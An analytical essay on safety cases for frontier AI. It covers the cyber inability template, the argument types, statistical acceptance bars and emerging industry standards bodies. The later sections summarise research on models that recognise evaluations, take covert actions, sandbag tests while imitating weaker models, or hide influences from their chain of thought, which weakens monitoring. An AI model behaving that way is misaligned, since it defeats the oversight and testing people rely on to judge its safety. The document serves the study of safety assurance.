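Goemans and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI published the cyber template in November 2024. It sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because, even without safeguards, it gives attackers no significant new help. They present the template as a proof of concept and do not claim it guarantees safety.

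The first step divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. The side claim here, that there is no third kind, is true by definition.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. The template works through one risk model, in which the model helps a "technical non-expert" match a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer cannot test this on real infrastructure, so it instead uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. If the model scores below the apprentice level, the developer concludes that it would not give the non-expert that much help in reality. This step depends on side claims that the exercises resemble real work, that the pass mark is set correctly, and that the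 testers drew out everything the model could do.

Setting the pass mark properly requires measuring how well people do on the same exercises. Goemans and colleagues admit that study participants may lack the motivation of real attackers, and that the argument loses credibility without reliable data on people. They also advise developers to start with the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That is doubtful, because an AI model might be little use to a beginner and still let an expert run many more attacks at once. Goemans and colleagues do list the effect of AI on the number and scale of attacks as a topic for further research. A reviewer who disagrees with this half of the argument can still point to the exact step they dispute.

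The other half is about novel attacks. Claim C2.2 is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Developers cannot test a model's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template uses three other pieces of evidence: the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a protocol for revising the safety case, and has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

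Feakins and colleagues object that the claim rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. This is more serious than the notational fault they take it to be, because the evidence supports a different claim, that the harm from a novel attack would be limited. All three protocols could be excellent and the model could still enable such an attack, which the developer would then notice and respond to.

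Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the template in 2025 for their study of confidence. All their details are hypothetical, and they do not claim that the result is a strong argument. The table below adapts their version and adds the side claims about monitoring and revision, as well as the five-day limit, which follows from the other figures.

| Claim | Support | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
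| A novel attack made with the model's help does no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days | No past novel attack did more than that in the seven days after its detection | Past attacks are a fair guide to attacks made with AI |
| The developer detects a new type of attack and takes the model offline within seven days | The three claims below | The three activities follow one another without delay |
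| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | Records of the monitoring | The monitoring covers the places where such attacks would show up |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | The revision protocol | Staff can apply the protocol to an attack that nobody foresaw |
| The model goes offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | A successful test of the emergency protocol | The test was representative of real conditions |

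The second row now follows deductively from the three rows below it. If detection takes at most one day, revision at most five and shutdown at most one, with no delay between them, the whole process takes at most seven days. Barrett and colleagues recommend building every deductive step from two rules. Conjunction introduction joins true statements into one, and *modus ponens* then applies an "if this, then that" statement to the result. These rules are so simple that writers seldom get them wrong, and any real disagreement is about whether the statements are true.

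Writing out the argument also exposes problems that the original diagram did not show. The conclusion changes from "no risk" to damage of up to $1 billion, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. That figure covers only financial damage, as Barrett and colleagues point out. The two seven-day periods also do not match, because the figure for past attacks starts at detection and so leaves out any earlier damage. Taking the model offline would not stop an attack already under way, and a developer that had released the model for download could not take it offline at all.

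Barrett and colleagues then add a defeater to the last row: evidence that the company would not follow its emergency protocol under pressure. Goemans and colleagues had listed a similar one, that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Barrett's defeater casts doubt on the side claim that the test was representative. Under Assurance 2.0, the shutdown claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the safety case, are unsupported until someone resolves that doubt.

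The doubt is whether managers would let engineers switch the model off. Another technical drill would not answer this defeater, because the first one already showed that engineers can do it. The developer could give the decision to someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on sales, or to an outside body, and then hold an unannounced exercise that costs the company real revenue. Records of the company withdrawing products at a loss would be even better evidence. The writers could not accept the problem as a residual doubt, because Assurance 2.0 reserves that category for minor doubts.

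The defeater for monitoring is even harder to answer. Attackers try hard to avoid detection and sometimes exploit flaws for long periods without anyone noticing. Barrett and colleagues think this doubt would quite likely stand, and if it is serious and nobody can reduce it, the case fails. To continue their illustration, they assume that monitoring detects every attack, but sometimes late. Even then, accepting the remaining risk means estimating the damage from attacks that nobody has imagined. They suggest that developers might do better to argue that society could withstand such an attack, which would require different evidence. For now, a developer probably cannot honestly complete this half of the template.

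### Four types of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments that AI is safe into four types, which they call inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They expect developers to rely on these types roughly in that order as models become more powerful.

Inability arguments have the most settled method. Writers broadly agree on the steps, which the cyber template follows for conventional attacks. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence and close to ready for use, especially when the developer shows a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. To check for hidden abilities, testers train the model further on examples of people doing the task, but Clymer and colleagues say the assumptions behind this are not well understood. They also rate inability arguments as weak for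 very capable models, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

In a control argument, the developer claims that a capable model cannot cause the harm because of safeguards it has placed around the model. The methods for supporting these arguments are still developing.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause serious harm but reliably will not. The developer tests the model in many situations and argues that it will behave the same way in use. This is difficult because users collectively put far more effort into making a model misbehave than any test team can, and because rare inputs may trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing. For advanced systems, the developer must also rule out the possibility that the model is behaving well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave.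 Clymer and colleagues think a convincing argument of this kind will probably require fundamental research advances, so there is no settled method to teach or to review against.

Deference arguments rely on the advice of other AI systems that judge safety at least as well as human decision-makers. To use one, a developer first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy, so a deference argument has all the problems of a trustworthiness argument.

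Clymer and colleagues scored sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. The scores date from March 2024 and are the researchers' own estimates, but the general pattern is a problem for anyone planning a review system, because the best-developed methods suit less powerful models, which need them least.

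### The dispute over borrowing

AI researchers usually justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification holds only if the researchers also adopt those industries' techniques. In their view, the researchers have adopted the term but left out two essentials, hazard analysis and work throughout the life of the system.

Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and the events through which each could cause harm. They eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. They record what remains, and a named person decides whether to accept it. The safety argument explains and justifies this work. Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI literature starts instead with a few catastrophic capabilities and a decision about release. Clymer and colleagues,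 for example, define a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer might find that training has given a model a slightly wrong goal. Feakins and colleagues ask whether that becomes a hazard only once someone can foresee enough deaths, and who decides this. An engineer with a hazard log would record the flaw and track it from then on.

AI researchers did not overlook hazard analysis. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They ask developers to define the whole system, list the unacceptable outcomes, justify their assumptions about its use and divide it into subsystems. The developer then assesses each subsystem separately, and finally the ways they could interact. Goemans and colleagues suggest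 the same method, among others, for showing that a developer has identified every major area of risk. But their cyber template leaves that task, the hardest part of hazard analysis, for others to do.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that regulators should turn parts of safety cases into fixed standards where they can, saying this contradicts the flexibility that safety cases exist to provide. This objection is less convincing, because when a rule comes out of a published argument, the reasons for it are on record, and a regulator can withdraw the rule when they no longer hold.

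AI researchers hold that older methods cover only some of the problem. Goemans and colleagues think the wider literature offers "only a foundational methodology" that does not necessarily transfer well. Frontier models are opaque, so an engineer cannot list how each component might fail. They are also open-ended, so nobody can list all their uses. A sufficiently advanced model might deliberately perform badly in a test, and safety engineers have no standard argument for ruling that out. This view has some support within the assurance profession. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that they had seen existing assurance cases "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

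Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative example, a GSN diagram covering two hazardous events: a model that only appears to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is a better outline than one that begins at release, because developers have to explain what they did about a danger at each stage. However, the evidence comes from published research and existing techniques rather than from one particular system. Hazard analysis would improve the upper part of the diagram, where writers decide which harms to consider. To complete the lower part for a real model, a developer would still need capability tests and the new kinds of argument that go with them.

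### York's attempt to join the two

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues try to fit both kinds of work into one structure. Most of them work at the University of York, and Habli is one of the three critics just discussed. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and privacy. An integrated one connects the technical evidence with the people and organisations that use the system, and a grounded one is tied to established safety practice.

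In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the structure has four linked arguments. One covers ethics and trade-offs, and another covers the safety of the whole system in which a model operates, such as a car or a hospital procedure. A third covers models trained for a single purpose, and the fourth covers general-purpose models.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the links with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. One danger is that it recommends a drug for raising blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high. The designers deal with this at the technical level by penalising such recommendations during training. A reviewer should be able to trace the clinical danger down to the training method, and the results back up to the patient.

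York's researchers have published detailed argument patterns for three of the four parts. For the fourth, general-purpose models, they point to evaluations, audits, adversarial testing and the early templates from AI researchers. The BIG argument therefore shows a hospital or car maker where an argument about a frontier model would fit into its safety case, but does not provide a new way to write that argument. This is useful because a hospital that builds on a frontier model can rarely examine the model itself and will need the developer to supply the argument.

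Habli and colleagues also argue that a model cannot cause harm by itself. A beginner using one to make a biological weapon would also need the intention and the resources. That is a good reason to include users and safeguards in the argument. This reasoning helps less with misuse by the public, where the "wider system" is society and nobody is responsible for writing a safety case for society.

### The AI Security Institute's templates

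AISI made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Besides the cyber template, its researchers have worked, sometimes with outside collaborators, on a sketch for control arguments, an example case for safeguards against misuse, and a sketch for alignment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) builds on a proposal to train AI systems by having them argue against each other. Feakins and colleagues list these documents alongside similar work by AI companies and independent groups, and say that none of the research had gone through formal peer review.

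*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, published by AISI researchers in 2025, sets out open problems. According to Feakins and colleagues, these include which notation to use, what the top-level goal should be and how far current training encourages deception. The first two are basic questions, yet safety cases already appear in developers' safety policies. Until somebody settles them, two developers with similar models could produce safety cases that a regulator cannot compare.

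Feakins and colleagues also criticise the paper for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the opposite is more likely. The cyber example supports their view, because the hardest doubt about the shutdown claim concerned the company's managers, who would be under more pressure to keep a more valuable model running.

### Research that is still needed

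Goemans and colleagues suggest that the core challenge may be knowing when an analysis is complete, because crucial questions about which risks and tests to include often remain open. Better templates alone will not answer those questions. Four pieces of research would help most:

1. Researchers need to find out which methods of hazard identification work for general-purpose systems. Several teams could study the same model separately, some using engineering methods and others using expert workshops, and then compare their lists. If the lists barely overlap, no single team's list is close to complete. The researchers could later check all of them against recorded misuse and accidents. Regulators would also have to decide which harms belong in a safety case at all, since a method cannot settle that.

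2. Developers need templates that someone has tested. A developer should fill one in with results from a real model and let an outside team attack the argument, then publish the defeaters that survive, leaving out sensitive details. The cyber template also needs better measurements of how people perform on its exercises, and a check on whether models that fail them fail at realistic work too. Reviewers should be wary of any template that has never led anyone to conclude that a model was unsafe.

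3. There are no agreed rules for updating a safety case. Clymer and colleagues want a fresh assessment whenever the approved period of use is extended, and want auditors to withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates the case, but neither proposal tells a developer which claims to re-examine after a small change. Connecting a model to a new tool should reopen the test results but perhaps not the shutdown drill, while a change of management might do the reverse. To test a set of rules, researchers could apply it to past updates of a model and see whether it would have picked out the changes that turned out to matter.

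4. Nobody has shown that structured arguments help reviewers find errors. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. In a comparative trial, one team would write up the same evidence as an ordinary report and as a structured case, with the same planted errors in both. These could include a missing side claim, or two periods of seven days that start at different points. The researchers would assign reviewers to one version or the other at random and record how many errors they found, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took. A third group could receive the structured case with a list of defeaters, which might help them or might stop them looking any further. If the people reading the ordinary report did just as well, developers could give up the diagrams and spend the time on better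 evidence.

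## How much evidence is enough

A reviewer who has checked every step of a safety case and found no error still has to decide whether to accept it. The acceptance bar is the standard the reviewer requires the case to meet. To set it, somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, how confident the reviewer must be that the system's risk stays below that level, and what evidence can give that confidence.

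Developers often fail to separate these decisions. A developer that writes "The model scored below our threshold on every test" has given some evidence, but hasn't said how much risk the threshold allows or how sure it is of the result. The decisions also require different people. Engineers know best which tests are informative, but they have no special authority over how much danger the public should accept in return for better AI. Both engineers and the public should help set the required confidence, because it depends on the consequences of wrongly approving a model and of wrongly rejecting one.

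### Choosing a level of risk

Some older regulators have published numbers. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE called a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It also called a yearly risk above 1 in 5,000 intolerable for an accident that kills 50 or more people. If the permitted chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 would be 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit of 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues used in their illustration is a hundred times stricter.

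There are good reasons to be stricter with AI. Unlike a chemical plant, which endangers its neighbours, a model available worldwide could endanger people anywhere, including those who have never heard of it. Several developers also release several models each, and if 20 systems each posed the maximum allowed risk of 1 in 10 million a year, their combined risk would be 1 in 500,000 a year.

A single limit for events with "at least 1,000 deaths", though, applies equally to an event that kills 1,000 people and one that kills all eight billion. At 1 in 10 million a year, the first would cause an average of one death every 10,000 years, and the second an average of 800 deaths a year. Regulators of dams and chemical plants often address this problem by plotting a curve on which the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. A developer could do the same with three or four limits.

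Since AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of probabilities, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a compromise. A company would choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to decide whether to release a model. This seems sensible as long as the company publishes the level of risk it chose. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a threshold allows a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster.

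### What clean tests can show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If no failures occur, setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the bound is close to 3/*n*. Three thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim, at the 95% level, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

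The number of trials rises quickly if the tester sees even one failure:

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 trials | 300 trials | 470 trials | 630 trials |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials | 4,700 trials | 6,300 trials |
| Less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year | 30 million years | 47 million years | 63 million years |

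Testers have to set the number of trials beforehand, because if they keep going until the results look good, an unsafe system has more than a 5% chance of passing. A confidence level of 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have produced results this good less than 5% of the time. Saying that the rate is 95% likely to be below the limit is a different claim, and to make it analysts must also estimate how likely different failure rates were before the tests began.

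Three thousand tests without a failure are good evidence for some purposes but almost worthless for others. If an AI agent carries out ten million tasks a year, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 still means nearly 10,000 failures. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a news summary by the law firm Fladgate, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents acted outside bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. At that scale of use, there could be so many incidents even if the agents had passed a few thousand tests without a failure.

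Running a million copies at once would not shorten the 30 million years in the last row. The limit applies to the whole system with all its users, so a year of worldwide use counts as one system-year. If people hold ten billion conversations with the model in a year, then to meet the limit, the developer has to show that fewer than one conversation in 10<sup>17</sup> leads to catastrophe.

Aviation faced this problem first, when regulators wanted catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls to happen less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined whether anyone could establish this for software. They showed that if an analyst starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some number of hours without failing,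 the analyst should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. To conclude much more than that, the analyst needs strong grounds for trusting the program before seeing it run.

Littlewood and Strigini then looked for those grounds in the record of similar programs, the quality of the development process, several separately written versions of the program, and mathematical proof. They found that each could add some confidence, but even all of them together fell far short of a billion hours. So the argument beyond testing is necessary, but it may also fail. Airliner designers can at least add a mechanical backup to reduce their reliance on the software.

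A developer can do something similar by dividing the risk into factors. Suppose it expects one serious attempt to cause mass harm with its model every 100 years, and claims that 1 attempt in 1,000 would get past the safeguards and 1 attacker in 100 has the means to carry out the plan. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10 million a year. Three thousand good tests could support the safeguards figure, but the other two figures are about people and have to come from intelligence reports, past attacks and expert judgement.

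The multiplication is valid only if an attacker's skill at beating safeguards is unrelated to whether they have the means to carry out an attack. Suppose a tenth of attackers are highly capable. They get past the safeguards once in 100 attempts and have a one in ten chance of having the means, while the other attackers never get past the safeguards and never have the means. Across all attackers, the average chance is still 1 in 1,000 for getting past the safeguards and 1 in 100 for having the means, but the true risk is 1 in a million a year, ten times the limit. A reviewer who sees a very small number in a safety case should check for this mistake first.

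### Why AI tests break the assumptions

The rule of 3/*n* assumes independent trials that resemble real use. AI evaluations usually satisfy neither condition. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and generate many variations of each, and a model that refuses one variation tends to refuse the rest. Under the standard correction from survey statistics, 3,000 prompts in groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within each group, are equivalent to about 118 independent trials. This raises the bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 40.

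Failures in use also happen in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Once one person publishes a way around the model's safeguards, thousands of others can use it the same day. A developer that had measured a low, steady failure rate until then could infer little from it about the rate afterwards.

Making tests representative is even harder because attackers choose their inputs. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a billion, a tester who picks prompts at random will almost certainly never find it, but an attacker who searches deliberately might find it in a week and then use it every time. Testers therefore need to measure how much effort it takes to find a failure, which they can do only by paying skilled people to try. A developer that changes the model or its tools has a new system, and it can count the earlier clean trials only if it argues that the change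 made no difference.

### How doubt accumulates through a case

Even with sound tests, a little doubt remains about each of a case's many claims. Suppose the top claim depends on five subclaims all being true, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence that all five are true is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%.

Reviewers seldom know whether their doubts about different subclaims are independent. If a safety case needs five subclaims to be true and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, the worst case is that only one can be false at a time. The 5% doubts then add up, and confidence that all five are true falls to 75%. In the best case, the doubts all have the same cause, so the subclaims are either all true or all false, and confidence stays at 95%. Without more information, the reviewer can say only that confidence lies between 75% and 95%. With 20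 subclaims, the range would be zero to 95%, and independence would give 36%.

To guarantee 95% confidence in the top-level claim, however the subclaims depend on each other, a developer needs 99% confidence in each of five subclaims, or 99.75% in each of 20. This is one reason to keep a safety case short, but deleting claims from the document doesn't help if the conclusion still depends on them.

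Developers can also offer two arguments for the same conclusion, such as one based on capability tests and one based on a test of the safeguards. If the reviewer has 90% confidence in each argument and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1%. But suppose half of the doubt about each comes from a shared assumption, for instance that the model did not deliberately underperform in either test. The chance that both fail is then about 5%, so the second argument removes roughly half the doubt instead of nine tenths.

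How much safety a given level of confidence implies depends on how high the risk would be if the argument were wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point about scientific risk assessments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a safety case claims a risk of 1 in 10 million a year with 77% confidence, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument were flawed. The total is about 1 in 43,000, or 230 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the claimed number smaller would barely reduce the total, so the developer should spend its time checking the argument.

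### Methods for stating confidence

Most of the percentages in these calculations cannot come from counting failures, so someone has to estimate them. Barrett and colleagues, whose expanded cyber argument appeared in the discussion of defeaters, tried to assign probabilities to the lowest-level claims in such a case. They found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying improved the case because it made people examine what each claim meant and why they believed it.

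They also tried automating the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons anonymously and then revise their estimates. Language models played all the experts, which makes the procedure cheap and lets a reviewer read the reasons and run it again. But the estimates probably look more reliable than they are, because copies of a model share the same training and can all make the same mistake. A developer would also be relying on AI judgement to show that AI is safe.

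Roger Cooke developed one way to check experts' judgement. Alongside the questions being studied, experts answer test questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know. Those who give accurate and suitably uncertain answers get more weight in the final estimate. Good test questions are hard to find for AI, because someone may know a great deal about how often past models resisted attack and still be wrong about the next one.

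*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) shows that elicitation can provide numerical estimates of risk, but also how unreliable it can be. For this study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if a set of safeguards was also in place.

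The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million, though it concerns AI in general and not a single system. Anyone who believed these experts could not accept an inability argument for a model that passed the test, and would want very strong evidence about its safeguards. But most of the experts did not expect models to reach that level until after 2030, and the institute's own follow-up indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in 2025. Since they misjudged measurable progress by at least five years, there is reason for caution about their estimates of risks that nobody can measure.

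Safety researchers have proposed many methods for combining the percentages. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). Some used networks of conditional probabilities, and others weighed evidence with rules that leave part of the belief unassigned. The inventors had usually supported their methods with examples that gave plausible answers. Graydon and Holloway altered the details of those examples and showed that every method could produce implausible results.

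A weighted average of confidence in a case's claims can be high even when the case fails. If a case has ten necessary claims, equally weighted, and nine have 99% confidence while one is certainly false, the average is 89%, although the conclusion does not follow. More sophisticated methods avoid this error but introduce others that are harder to see. Graydon and Holloway objected to using these techniques for critical decisions before anyone had validated them, but they did not claim that quantification was hopeless.

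Their criticism applies even more strongly to AI, because nobody has a record of past safety cases to check the numbers against. A developer should still give a range of confidence for each important claim, with the reasons and the names of the people who judged it. It can calculate bounds such as 75–95% to show how doubts might combine. It should not print "87% confident" on the front page, because board members would remember the number and forget how it was produced. They would learn more from a sentence naming the claim most likely to be wrong and the consequences if it were.

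### How AI evidence is getting weaker

Test results count as evidence for a claim only to the extent that they would have been different if the claim were false. Suppose a safe model would pass a test 99% of the time, and an unsafe model that recognises the test would pass 90% of the time. A reviewer who was 80% sure that the model was safe should be about 81% sure after seeing it pass. Running the test again adds even less evidence, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

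In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect discrimination gets 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, the kind of behavior that matters most in tests of autonomous systems.

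Models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers then found that making the models more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased them. The rate in use could therefore be higher than 0.4%, and the evaluations alone can't show how much higher.

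Developers have since replaced the models in these studies with stronger ones, and the problem has probably grown. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected the main forms of alignment auditing to degrade further and models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained. He gave no measurements to support this forecast, but he had access to unreleased models and no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it was to show that they were safe.

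Tests also stop being useful when models get too good at them. Pachocki noted that GPT-4 was already close to the top of most of the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. A test stops supporting an inability argument even earlier, once the model matches the relevant experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems that Götting and colleagues published in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. The developer can no longer use this test to show that the model couldn't help someone make a weapon, although a high score doesn't prove that it could, because real laboratory work needs skills that the questions leave out.

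In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The burden of proof should fall on showing that a model is below the threshold, as it did here. The decision also meant that the safety argument rested on the safeguards rather than on the model's inability to help with such weapons.

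A model may score low because the testers failed to draw out everything it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues, including AISI researchers, studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which then did badly on purpose in certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably tell which ones. Questioning the models failed when a capable one convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on even a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models, but it also improved honest models, so the blue team could not treat improvement as proof of deception.

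Developers can still make inability arguments despite this result, because they can use a model's score after further training to estimate what it can do, without knowing whether it was hiding anything. However, the red team had trained its models to underperform in a particular way, and further training might be less effective at revealing the abilities of a future model that learned to underperform by itself.

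Developers hoped to make up for some of these weaknesses by reading the chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested how reliable this text is. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then checked how often a model mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A monitor that relied on the chain of thought would miss the hint's influence in most of them.

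*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025), a later study by OpenAI, was more encouraging. It ran 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that reading the chain of thought detected misbehaviour better than watching actions alone. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then used had not made monitoring materially harder. But at the same level of ability, smaller models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor than larger ones that reasoned less. By November 2026, according to Infocom, OpenAI had found that monitoring was getting harder as models became more capable. A safety case that depends on monitoring therefore needs fresh measurements for each model, because a detection rate measured on an earlier model is likely to be too high for a newer one.

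### Who might set the bar

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to set common standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that they planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

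Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned standards authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not explained how the authority would enforce anything. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, reported that the founders had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide testing with the government's testing centre. 李 also reported that they did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

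The plan has weakened since Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July 2026. His version had backing from Washington, a board with a majority of independent experts, and a review of up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The review would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States. FINRA itself works under government oversight. Without government backing or a power to refuse, the new authority could publish an acceptance bar but not make a company meet it.

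It could still do useful technical work, such as specifying how many trials a claim needs and how testers should count related prompts. Its founders are badly placed to decide how much risk the public should bear, since they profit from the releases. Competition law may also limit what they can agree on. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety, but Fladgate reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He would probably worry less about an agreement on test methods than about one to hold back products.

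The obvious public alternative in the United States is the Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it is poorly equipped for the job. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

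International standards bodies have experience writing rules that auditors can apply, but their existing work on AI doesn't set a bar for accepting a model as safe enough. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation should manage AI, and a company can comply without showing that any particular model meets such a bar. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer because it requires developers who sign it to define tiers of risk and explain which they consider acceptable, though each developer still chooses its own tiers.

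Political agreements have so far left others to write the standard of evidence. In November 2026, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies joined the "Paris call", which commits them to common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that enforcement was unclear and that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. In Washington, six companies signed a 308-word voluntary accord in September. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) quoted David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, calling the accord "no substitute for hard law".

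At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will write those standards themselves, and the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist.

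### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

The most specific suggestion for a common bar comes from OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who proposed that developers should demonstrate their safeguards at each capability threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, they described the thresholds as limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and said these could rise as safety methods improved.

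They want to define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures, as logarithms, for a dataset drawn from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that began to produce important new mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the latest of the three models. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be.

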